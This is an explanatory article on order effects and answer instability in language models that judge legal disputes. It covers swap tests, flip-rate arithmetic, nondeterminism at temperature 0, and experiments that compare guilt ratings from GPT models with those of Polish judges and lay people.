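# Order effects in how language models weigh evidence and arguments in legal disputes

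## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the same material is presented. Psychologists have looked for order effects in jurors for more than sixty years. Language models now process evidence and arguments in legal disputes too, and researchers have begun to run similar experiments on them.

Suppose a landlord keeps £600 of a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop. The landlord has an inventory, signed by both of them on the day the tenant moved in, that lists the worktop as undamaged. The tenant has a letter from the previous tenant, who remembers putting a hot pan down there. Someone gives both documents to a language model and asks who should get the £600. The model answers that the tenant should when the inventory comes first, but that the landlord should when the same documents, word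 for word, are given in the opposite order.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. Here the prompt contains instructions, followed by the two documents and the question. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on criminal cases. They put the general instructions in a "system message" and the case and question in a "user message", which is a common arrangement. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, with 0 the least random.

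A prompt is a single run of text, so one document has to come before the other. Each request starts afresh unless the user includes earlier exchanges. A judge model (a language model asked to decide a dispute) can therefore read the same case in both orders with no memory of the first reading. A juror would remember the first reading, which is why experiments on people usually compare groups of jurors who get the case in different orders.

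### Primacy, recency and position bias

An order effect is called a primacy effect when earlier material gets more weight and a recency effect when later material does. The example shows a recency effect, because the £600 went to whoever's document came last.

Position bias is a tendency to favour whatever is in a given position, regardless of its content. A judge model with an extreme bias towards the second position would award the money to the second party even if both documents were blank. A single dispute is not enough to distinguish this from recency, because both give the same pair of answers, one for each order. The terms also vary between fields. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 15 judge models on pairs of answers to general and programming questions, uses "primacy" and "recency" only for the direction of a position bias.

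The kind of material being reordered also matters. In the deposit dispute it was items of evidence, each of which bears on a question of fact. It could also have been the parties' arguments, such as a page from the landlord's lawyer and a page from the tenant's, both discussing the same documents. Or it could have been the answer options, with "A: landlord, B: tenant" becoming "A: tenant, B: landlord". The options carry no information about the burn, so swapping them gives the model no reason to change its verdict. When reordering evidence or arguments changes the verdict, the model could have made a mistake in weighing them.

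Bessis and colleagues distinguish the order of evidence from the position of answer options because, they argue, the first affects how a reader combines information over time, while the second matters when the reader answers. They concede that this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Reversing two blocks of evidence also changes where each block sits in the prompt, so their own experiment does not separate the effect of the evidence's order from the effect of its position. They suggest that later studies could add filler text to separate the two.

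### Why the order should not matter

The usual standard is that the same material should lead to the same verdict. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) states it for criminal courts, and Bessis and colleagues apply it to models. The standard requires only consistency, so a judge model that awards the £600 to the landlord in both orders meets it even if the landlord is lying.

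Probability theory gives the standard some support. Bayes' rule says how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose that before anyone produces a document, the tenant is as likely as not to have made the burn, so the odds are 1:1. The signed inventory is four times as likely to exist if the tenant made the burn as it is if the burn was already there, so it multiplies the odds by 4. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, by Qiao and Lagnado, describes it as the standard measure of the strength of evidence in legal and forensic work. The previous tenant's letter is half as likely to exist if the tenant made the burn, so it multiplies the odds by 1/2.

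- Inventory first: 1 × 4 = 4, then 4 × 1/2 = 2.
- Letter first: 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/2 × 4 = 2.

Either way, the odds that the tenant made the burn end at 2:1, a probability of two in three. In a civil case, where the more likely account wins, the landlord keeps the money.

Order makes no difference to the result even when documents overlap, as real ones do, and the second adds less once the first is known. Suppose the letting agent also remembers a clean worktop, but partly from having seen the inventory. The agent's memory might multiply the odds by 2.5 on its own and by only 1.25 after the inventory. The inventory then multiplies the odds by 4 on its own and by 2 after the agent's memory. Both orders multiply the odds by 5, since 4 × 1.25 = 5 and 2.5 × 2 = 5. Bessis and colleagues give the general rule as P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B): the probability of A, times the probability of B once A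 is known, equals the same product with A and B exchanged.

Engel and colleagues hold that the order of evidence should not bias the outcome, even though nobody decides cases by multiplying odds. They point out that Bayes' rule needs unambiguous inputs, which courts seldom have, and that jurors instead build a story that makes sense of conflicting evidence. They don't regard this as second-rate reasoning. Order probably shouldn't matter under the story model either, because a story that best explains twelve pieces of evidence is the best explanation of them in any order.

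The arithmetic also shows that an order effect should be measured only after all the evidence has been presented. Halfway through the deposit dispute, the two readings are 4:1 for the landlord and 2:1 for the tenant, and they should differ because they rest on different evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three instalments. In one condition the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and in the other it came last. After the first instalment GPT-5, instructed to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87.0% of cases in the first condition and 21.9% in the second. That 65-point gap is not an order effect, because the model had seen different evidence in each condition. The verdicts are comparable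 only after the last instalment, when the evidence is the same in both. Cheng and colleagues report that all six of their models departed from the "order invariance expected under Bayesian updating", in the direction of primacy, and that telling the models to update in a Bayesian way did not eliminate the effect.

### When the order may properly matter

Some arguments depend on what came before them. If the landlord's lawyer writes "the letter is worthless, because its author left two years before the worktop was fitted", the sentence makes sense only to someone who knows about the letter. Putting it first changes the order but also makes the text harder to understand. Reversing the speeches in a trial can cause the same problem, because some of them are replies. In US federal criminal trials the prosecution makes its closing argument, the defence responds and the prosecution rebuts, while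 German law gives the defendant the last word. A cleaner comparison swaps two opening arguments that each make sense alone.

The order of events is likewise a fact about the case. Whether the tenant signed the inventory before or after the burn appeared matters a great deal, and a model that ignored this would judge the case badly. Hearsay is a subtler example. *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, by Phillips and Hahn, uses Bayes' rule to examine how the value of a report changes when two witnesses of unequal reliability trade places in the chain that passed it on. Who told whom is part of what happened, so changing it produces a different case.

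The effect of narrative order is less clear to interpret. Qiao and Lagnado cite a 1992 study by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in which jurors' decisions depended on whether the evidence followed the order of the story or was grouped by issue. A scrambled file is harder to understand, so a reader may reasonably be less sure of a decision. This is a reason to keep each side's material in a sensible order and swap only which side comes first.

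### What human jurors do

People often fail the standard, and recency is the better-documented failure. Engel and colleagues found recency in two online experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about an invented theft from a company safe. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) reports that in a mock trial of this design, 32% of mock jurors convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, compared with 40% when the two kinds alternated. Recency also affects professional judges. When Enescu and Kuhn sent a filmed mock trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges, placing a defence eyewitness last led to significantly fewer convictions. Guilt ratings from Polish lawyers and lay people also tended to show recency.

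Results vary across studies, and several older ones found primacy. In *Law and order effects* (2022), 407 law students showed recency in their estimates of how likely the suspect was to be guilty, but not in how often they convicted. The effect also seems to depend on when people are asked for a judgment. Qiao and Lagnado had 159 people judge a case with four items of evidence on each side. Those who gave a fresh judgment after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and at 48% when the defence did. Those who judged each side's evidence as a block showed no reliable difference in their final judgment. These findings explain why researchers tested language models for order effects, but it would be rash to assume from them that a model will favour the last speaker.

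### The swap test

The standard way to measure an order effect is a swap test, in which the model judges the same case twice, with the order of the two sides reversed and everything else unchanged, and the two answers are compared. Suppose a model judges 100 disputes this way and names one winner each time. In 80 disputes, it picks the same party both times. In the other 20, the verdict changes with the order. The model picks whichever party comes first in 15 of these and whichever comes second in 5.

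Two numbers summarise the result. Write f1 for the share of disputes that go to whoever is first, here 0.15, and f2 for the share that go to whoever is second, here 0.05. The flip rate is the share of disputes in which a different party wins after the reversal:

flip rate = f1 + f2 = 0.15 + 0.05 = 20%

The first-party share is the share of all readings in which the party in first place wins. There are 200 readings. Each of the 80 stable disputes contributes one win for the first place, because its winner stands first in exactly one of the two readings. The 15 disputes contribute two wins each and the 5 contribute none, which makes 80 + 30 + 0 = 110 wins out of 200. In general:

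first-party share = 1/2 + (f1 − f2)/2 = 0.50 + 0.05 = 55%

A share of 50% means no net position bias, but order can still change individual verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The model in the middle row below looks even-handed on average and still changes a fifth of its verdicts.

| Same winner both times | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times | Flip rate | First-party share |
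|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 55% |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 55% |

The last row has the same first-party share as the top row but half as many flips, so neither number can replace the other. However, the flip rate must be at least twice the difference between the first-party share and 50%. If the share is 55%, for example, at least a tenth of the verdicts flipped.

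Studies of tasks outside the law have found results similar to the middle row. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now, on a set of general questions called MT-Bench, and each had a flip rate of 18%. Their net leanings were 0.02 and 0.01 on a scale from −1 (entirely towards the first place) to 1 (entirely towards the second). *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports on one model that compared pairs of items for two political science replications. Its flip rates were similar, at 8.8% and 8.5%, but it leaned towards the second item by about 3.6 percentage points in one replication and barely leaned in the other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 29 questions and found an overall preference for the first answer small enough to be due to chance, yet position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the questions when each was analysed separately.

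At the other extreme, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on pairs of answers to general prompts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the models chose the first answer in 77.8% of readings. With these figures, the formulas give an f2 of about zero, which means that in practically every pair where the winner changed, the models chose whichever answer came first.

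These studies use different names for much the same measure. Shi and colleagues report "position consistency", which is 100% minus the flip rate. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses "swap error" and *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses "position flip". When a judge model gives a rating instead of naming a winner (for instance, a guilt score from 1 to 10), the order effect is the difference between the average ratings in the two orders.

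Reading every dispute once, always with the claimant first, can't replace the swap test. If claimants win 60 of 100 cases that way, they may have had the stronger cases or benefited from being read first, and there is no way to tell which from that figure alone. A swap test also needs a check for repeat noise, the disagreement between a model's answers to identical prompts, because noise may cause some of the flips. In *JEV versus LLMs*, noise can explain only a small part of them, since identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

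A flip rate also depends on the disputes tested as much as on the model. Shi and colleagues found that judge models were least consistent when the two answers were close in quality, as one would expect, since a small order effect can change the outcome of a close case but not a lopsided one. If the 100 disputes above were combined with 100 hopeless claims that the model rejects in both orders, its flip rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the outcomes of the same 20 disputes would still depend on the order.

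## How much a verdict moves when the same question is asked again

A judge model may award the £600 to the tenant on one run and to the landlord on the next, even with the same documents in the same order. This variation can be mistaken for an order effect. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often verdicts vary this way on hard legal questions.

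### Five hundred divided appeals

They began with decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three. They kept only cases in which one judge dissented, since a split panel suggests a difficult question. They dropped very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural matters, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out lawsuits based on state law, which varies from state to state.

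OpenAI's o1 model condensed each of the 500 decisions into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. Its instructions were to make the two sides equally strong, to give no hint of how the court had ruled, and to change the names, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each question ends by asking the model being tested to think step by step about which of two named parties should prevail. The questions average 665 words.

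One question concerns a Colorado statute that closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted to use them for direct advertising. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme challenged the statute on free speech grounds. They had been using the records to write to people charged with traffic and alcohol offences.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 every question 20 times. These were leading models at the time and are now several generations old. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed whatever other settings they could to reduce randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers didn't all name the same party.

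| Model | Unstable questions out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% |

In a further test on 50 of the questions, o1 itself was unstable on 14. Its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

On the Colorado question, GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of 20 runs, Claude 3.5 in 11 and Gemini 1.5 in 10. The governing test is whether a restriction goes further than the state's interest requires, and the models sometimes concluded that this one did and sometimes that it didn't. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments or interests differently from one run to the next.

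The three models mostly gave unstable verdicts on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, though that is about twice the 11.5 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. One list of unstable questions therefore won't work for every model.

All 20 prompts for a question were identical, so the same side's arguments always came first, and the same party was always named first in the closing sentence. None of this instability can therefore be an order effect. A stable model could still have order effects, because one that always sided with the first party would score 100% for stability. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) later used five of the questions in a test of opposing briefs that did reverse the order.

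### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

The European Patent Office tells users of its legal AI tool, in *Why don't I get the same answer to the same prompt*, that language models use statistical methods rather than fixed rules. That is a fair explanation of why answers vary at ordinary temperatures, but at temperature 0 the software does follow a fixed rule. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text.

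A model often doesn't give the same answer when asked the same question again, because the scores it uses to choose each word shift slightly. These scores come from very long sums, and a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose it kept only three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

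*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why the sequence can change between two identical requests. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Another user's request that arrives at the same moment can therefore alter the last digits of the scores, even though none of its text enters anyone else's prompt.

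Usually this makes no difference, because one token is well ahead. When the top two are nearly tied, the other one can win, and the model then continues from that different token. Horace He asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to say something about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slows the model down. In a separate speed test, the fastest version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

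*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account of batches and near-ties. That account probably applies to judge models too, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not check because the companies that own the models run them on their own servers. A model that reasons step by step about a divided appeal writes hundreds of words before it names a winner, and any near-tie along the way could lead it to give more weight to a different argument. This would fit what the legal expert saw.

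### Repeat tests on newer models

Newer models still vary in their answers, and how much they vary depends heavily on the task. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran each of its legal tasks 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, but only 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis. An answer counted as consistent only if both its reasoning and its outcome matched, so the second range doesn't show how often verdicts changed.

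Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked language models whether a given statement follows from a contract, contradicts it or is not mentioned in it. They sent each of 30 such questions to every model 12 times, in the same words. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on every question, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24. These contract questions have an accepted right answer, which makes them easier to answer consistently than appeals that split the judges.

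Models can be even more consistent when a clear rule decides the matter. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner describes an experiment on which jurisdiction's law governs a case. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency, while human judges reached varying results. Models are less consistent on more open-ended tasks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), one model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, and the two sets of lists had an overlap score of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% for two human experts.

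In a test outside the law, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times each at temperature 0 on pairs of answers to general prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, so even models from the same company can differ widely. Verdicts change more often when the contest is close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used a pair of models chosen because they were almost evenly matched, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed on a rerun.

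### The noise floor

To show an order effect, an experiment must find that changing the order changes the winner more often than repeating an identical prompt does. The rate for identical prompts can be calculated from how often the model gives its usual answer.

Call this probability p, and suppose that each run is independent and has to name one of two parties. Two runs disagree if the first gives the usual answer and the second doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Together:

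chance that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, two runs of the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 14.7% when p = 0.92 and 5.8% when p = 0.97. A swap test compares two runs, and either can depart from the usual answer, so its noise is this rate rather than 1 − p, which is the rate for a single run (8% when p = 0.92).

Both values of p come from Suttle and Lillis, who asked 20 judge set-ups to decide 15 divided appeals without seeing any arguments. They report only an average for each set-up, so we can't tell how the noise is spread over the cases. Suppose a model always gives the same verdict in 84 disputes out of 100 and picks either side with equal probability in the other 16. Its average p is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92. Two runs can disagree only in those 16 disputes, and do so half the time, so they disagree in 8%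 of all disputes, rather than the 14.7% expected if p were 0.92 in every dispute.

This happens because the curve 2p(1 − p) is concave (it bends downwards), so the average of the results for separate cases can never exceed the result for the average p. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on average disagreement. The coin-toss model gives the lower bound. With two possible answers, the usual one has a p of at least 0.5, and for a given average p, disagreement is lowest when every case is either a certainty or a coin toss. The disagreement rate is then exactly 1 minus the average p.

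| Judge model in Suttle and Lillis | Average p | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 97% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 92% | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 83% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Real models probably fall somewhere between the two bounds. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran its models at temperature 1 and found that about 14% of verdicts changed on average, but many questions got the same verdict every time and a few got close to an even split. Ayyagari likewise found that the noise was concentrated in a minority of close calls.

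The upper bound holds only if the estimate of p is sound. A researcher identifies the "usual" answer by counting, and with few runs the count makes the model look more consistent than it is. With three runs per case, for example, the more common of two answers always has at least two thirds of the total, even if the model chooses at random. The noise can also change when the model reads arguments, because they may make a case closer or more one-sided, so a p measured without them is only an approximation.

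Counting disagreements directly avoids the first problem and shows what Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's shares mean for a swap test. The shares look alarming partly because 20 runs offer many chances for a stray answer. A model with p = 0.95 on a question has a 64% chance of being unstable on it by their definition, although two of its runs would disagree only 9.5% of the time. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, of which 19 (10%) disagree if one answer is stray and 100 (53%) disagree if the answers split ten to ten. Across all questions, two runs therefore disagreed on average between 1.1% and 5.6% of the time for Claude 3.5, between 4.3% and 22.6% for GPT-4o, and between 5.0% and 26.5% for Gemini 1.5. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were probably in the lower part of those ranges, because a disproportionate share of their unstable questions had only one or two stray answers.

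### When a flip counts as an order effect

Flips after a swap are evidence of an order effect only if they are more common than flips between identical prompts. The model in the earlier example changed its verdict in 20 of 100 disputes when the order was reversed. If its average p is 0.97, noise explains at most about 6 of those flips. If its average p is 0.92, noise could explain almost 15, and with only 100 disputes, the remaining 5 could easily be due to chance.

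The safest design tests identical and varied requests on the same cases at the same time. Zhang and colleagues did this for their contract questions, matching the 12 identical requests with 12 that varied the selection and order of both the other statements the model saw and the answers it had to give. The number of questions on which Claude Sonnet 5 never changed its answer fell from 29 to 23, a drop too large to put down to chance. For GPT-5.6 Terra it fell only from 24 to 22, so most of the instability under varied requests was already present under identical ones. *JudgeSense* (2026) does the same for the wording of instructions, scoring each of 25 judge models against a baseline of its agreement with itself on an identical prompt.

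Noise can also hide a substantial order effect. Suppose that reversing the documents in the deposit dispute moves the tenant's chance of winning from 90% to 70%. Two runs in opposite orders then disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. Two runs in the same order disagree 18% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, or 30% on average. Reversing the documents therefore moves the tenant's chance by 20 points but adds only 4 points to the flip rate. In general, the increase in the flip rate is the square of the shift in probability, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

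The first-party share is less vulnerable to repeat noise. If order has no effect and the tenant wins with probability p in either position, the landlord wins with probability 1 − p in either position, and the first-party share averages exactly 50% however noisy the model is. Repeat noise can flip the verdict in up to half of all cases, but it gives neither position a lasting advantage. A first-party share that stays away from 50% over many cases therefore needs another explanation.

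## Guilt ratings when incriminating evidence comes first or last

Random variation between repeated runs is less of a problem when a judge model gives ratings instead of naming a winner and the researcher averages many of them, because stray high and low ratings largely cancel out. Bessis and colleagues measured order effects in criminal cases this way. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, how likely a defendant was to be guilty, giving the incriminating evidence first in some runs and last in others. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

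The design comes from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), in which Wojciechowski, White and colleagues gave the same cases to 40 Polish judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people with no legal training. Three researchers worked on both studies, and they kept the materials, the rating scale and the question as similar as they could.

### Six Polish prosecutions

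All six cases are real prosecutions for offences dated between 2000 and 2015, cut down to a few hundred words. Each starts with the charge, followed by two parts, one incriminating and one exonerating. In one case, police searched Mateusz S. and found a packet of powder. A quick test suggested amphetamine, and he admitted buying it as amphetamine. The exonerating part is a laboratory report that the powder contained no amphetamine, only substances not on the legal list of banned drugs. In another case, police found Krzysztof B. drunk and climbing out of his own car in a ditch, and he told them he had been driving. He later said that a friend had been driving, and the friend and a building worker backed him up.

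Wojciechowski and colleagues delivered the cases in printed booklets and collected them about two weeks later. Each person read three of the cases with the incriminating part first and three with it last. They read at home, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in the intended order. A supervised repeat with 52 psychology students also found a recency effect, which makes the lack of supervision less of a worry.

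The models rated one case per session and carried nothing over to the next. For each of 720 trials, a program randomly picked one of the six cases, one of the two orders, and whether the model would give one rating or two. The model either rated the case once after reading all of it, or gave an intermediate rating after the first part and a final rating after the second. There were about 30 trials per combination, and the total was close to the 715 final ratings that people gave.

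The model had to rate how probable it was that the defendant had committed the alleged crime, on a scale from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"), and reply with only the number.

### How far the ratings moved

These are the average final ratings over all six cases:

| Who rated | Intermediate rating? | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
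| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

In every row, the defendant was rated guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last, which is a recency effect. The effect was at least as large in GPT-4o as in people, and much smaller in GPT-5.2. A statistical test confirmed that its size differed among the three.

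GPT-5.2's gap of 0.23 is less certain than the others. The program drew cases at random, so each average covers a slightly different mix of the six cases, and GPT-5.2's ratings vary far more between cases than between orders. If we treat the ratings as simple random samples, the gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.25. Bessis and colleagues account for the case in their statistical model and find a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 when they combine the one-rating and two-rating trials. They report no separate test for the one-rating trials, so it's possible that GPT-5.2 shows almost no order effect when it reads the whole file and answers once.

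People with legal training also showed the effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.1 is about one point of the original scale. The effect was 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for defence lawyers. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.073), but the experiment included so few prosecutors and defence lawyers that it could easily have missed a real difference. The judges' effect was about three times GPT-5.2's average of 0.4 points. GPT-5.2 was therefore more consistent than the judges on these six cases, though not necessarily more accurate.

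Bessis and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1, then repeated the experiment at 0.2 to see whether randomness explained the results. At each temperature, they averaged the ratings for each combination of case, order and number of ratings, which gave 24 averages. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's order effect persists at the lower temperature, but weak evidence that GPT-5.2's does. Differences between the cases account for more than nine tenths of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings, and they would keep the correlation high even without an order effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if the order effect had disappeared completely at 0.2, the correlation would still be about 0.99 for GPT-5.2, but it would be about 0.94 for GPT-4o, well below the observed 0.996.

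### What an intermediate rating does

An intermediate rating adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change the final one. It did, and it affected people and the two models differently. This table shows how much higher or lower the final rating was when there had been an earlier one:

| Who rated | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
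| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

People who had already given a rating reacted more strongly to the next piece of evidence. They ended up more convinced of innocence when the exonerating evidence came last, and more convinced of guilt when the incriminating evidence did. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. They had predicted it from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In the model, answering a question changes the person's state of mind, so later evidence acts on a different starting point.

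Asking GPT-4o for an intermediate guilt rating raised its final rating in both orders, even when the remaining evidence was exonerating. Bessis and colleagues call this a "measurement bias" to distinguish it from the human pattern. Asking GPT-5.2 for an intermediate rating raised its final rating when the incriminating evidence came last, but made practically no difference when the exonerating evidence came last.

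One explanation Bessis and colleagues consider is anchoring, in which the model's first rating stays in the conversation and pulls the second towards it. This fits only half of GPT-4o's results. A first rating given after the incriminating part alone should be high, and GPT-4o's final rating did rise in that case. A first rating given after the exonerating part alone should be low and pull the final rating down, but GPT-4o's final rating rose most in that case. People's first ratings did follow the expected pattern, averaging 0.76 on the 0-to-1 scale after an incriminating part and 0.36 after an exonerating one. Bessis and colleagues don't report the models' first ratings, so GPT-4o's may not have followed this pattern.

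The extra question also changes the layout of the prompt. In a two-rating trial, the second part arrives after the model has answered once, which could give that part more weight whatever the earlier question was about. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this by asking a question unrelated to guilt in the middle. If the final ratings still moved, the cause would be the interruption rather than the model's earlier opinion.

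The human evidence on early judgments is also mixed. In the classroom repeat, the Evaluation Bias appeared when students first read the cases but not when they reread them three weeks later, while the recency effect appeared both times. Wojciechowski and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors with a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence as supporting it, which works in the opposite direction. In one experiment by Qiao and Lagnado, people who judged evidence in blocks also rated guilt halfway through, much as in the two-rating trials here, and showed no reliable order effect. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a block, and again there was no reliable difference (61% against 55%). However, both experiments used the same case, and order effects vary considerably between cases.

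These effects matter for software that assesses a case file in stages. Suppose a prosecutor's office scores each file when the police submit it and again when the defence responds. The exonerating material would usually come last. With GPT-4o, the early score would then raise the final guilt rating from 3.54 to 4.24, whereas the human results suggest it would help the defendant. If the incriminating material came last instead, the rating would be 6.04. The same evidence can produce average ratings 2.5 points apart, depending on its order and on whether the model was asked for an early score. For GPT-5.2, the range is 0.6 points.

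A simple precaution is to make the final assessment in a new session that contains the whole file and no earlier score. That would turn a two-rating trial into a one-rating trial. In this experiment, the order effect was smaller in one-rating trials for both models and for people, though the precaution wouldn't remove it.

### The effect in each case

An average over six cases can hide large differences between them. Wojciechowski and colleagues give the size of the order effect in people for each case, on the scale from 0 to 1:

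| Defendant and charge | Incriminating part | Exonerating part | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz S., possessing amphetamine | Quick test and confession | Laboratory finds no amphetamine | 0.29 |
| Lucjan L., using a forged building qualification | Number, seals and signature don't match official records | He says the office issued it to replace a damaged original | 0.21 |
| Krzysztof B., drink-driving | Police find him drunk, leaving his car | Friend says he was the driver | 0.19 |
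| Jakub P., selling cannabis to a minor | Buyer names him | Buyer withdraws the accusation | 0.11 |
| Jarosław O., threatening a debtor | Debtor and her partner describe threats | Two other witnesses don't confirm their account | 0.03 |
| Artur P., stealing a phone with another man | The other man blames him | Witness says only one person took it | 0.00 |

The standard errors are 0.04 or 0.05, so the bottom two effects can't be told apart from zero. The table gives only the size of each effect, so it doesn't show whether the small effect in Jarosław O.'s case was recency or primacy. Three of the six cases account for most of the total.

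Wojciechowski and colleagues offer reasons for the two extremes. The two parts of Mateusz S.'s case contradict each other so sharply that even a slight preference for the latest evidence could have a large effect. The two parts of Artur P.'s case barely conflict, because someone stole the phone in both and only the number of thieves is in dispute. Some readers also found this case confusing because it involves an Artur P., an Andrzej P. and an Adrian P. The English version given to the models adds to the confusion by calling Andrzej "Andrew" in one place.

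Another possible reason is that the parts make more sense in one order than the other. The laboratory tested Mateusz S.'s powder after the police did, so putting the laboratory report first presents the events out of order, and a reader could mistake the police's quick test for the later and better one. In Jakub P.'s case, the exonerating part says the buyer was "questioned again", which makes sense only to someone who knows about the first interview. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the confusing order of events, as well as from the parts' positions in the prompt.

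Bessis and colleagues plot the models' ratings for each case but, to keep the analysis simple, don't test whether the order effect differs between cases. It may differ, given how much it varies between cases in people. It may also be smaller in other case files, since Wojciechowski and colleagues chose these six partly because an order effect seemed plausible in them. They aimed to show that such effects can occur among legal professionals and don't claim that they occur generally.

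### Three altered prompts

Bessis and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by rewriting the general instructions, following OpenAI's advice on prompts. The original version addressed the model as "a helpful assistant". The "legal expert" version told it to act as a legal expert and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. The "meticulous" version told it to take its time and reason carefully. The "justify" version also told it to be ready to defend its rating by citing specific parts of the case. Each model did another 720 trials with each version.

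With the original instructions, the order effect averaged about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2 over one-rating and two-rating trials. The table shows how much each new version added to that or took away:

| Instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Meticulous | **−0.32** | +0.07 |
| Justify | −0.16 | **+0.39** |

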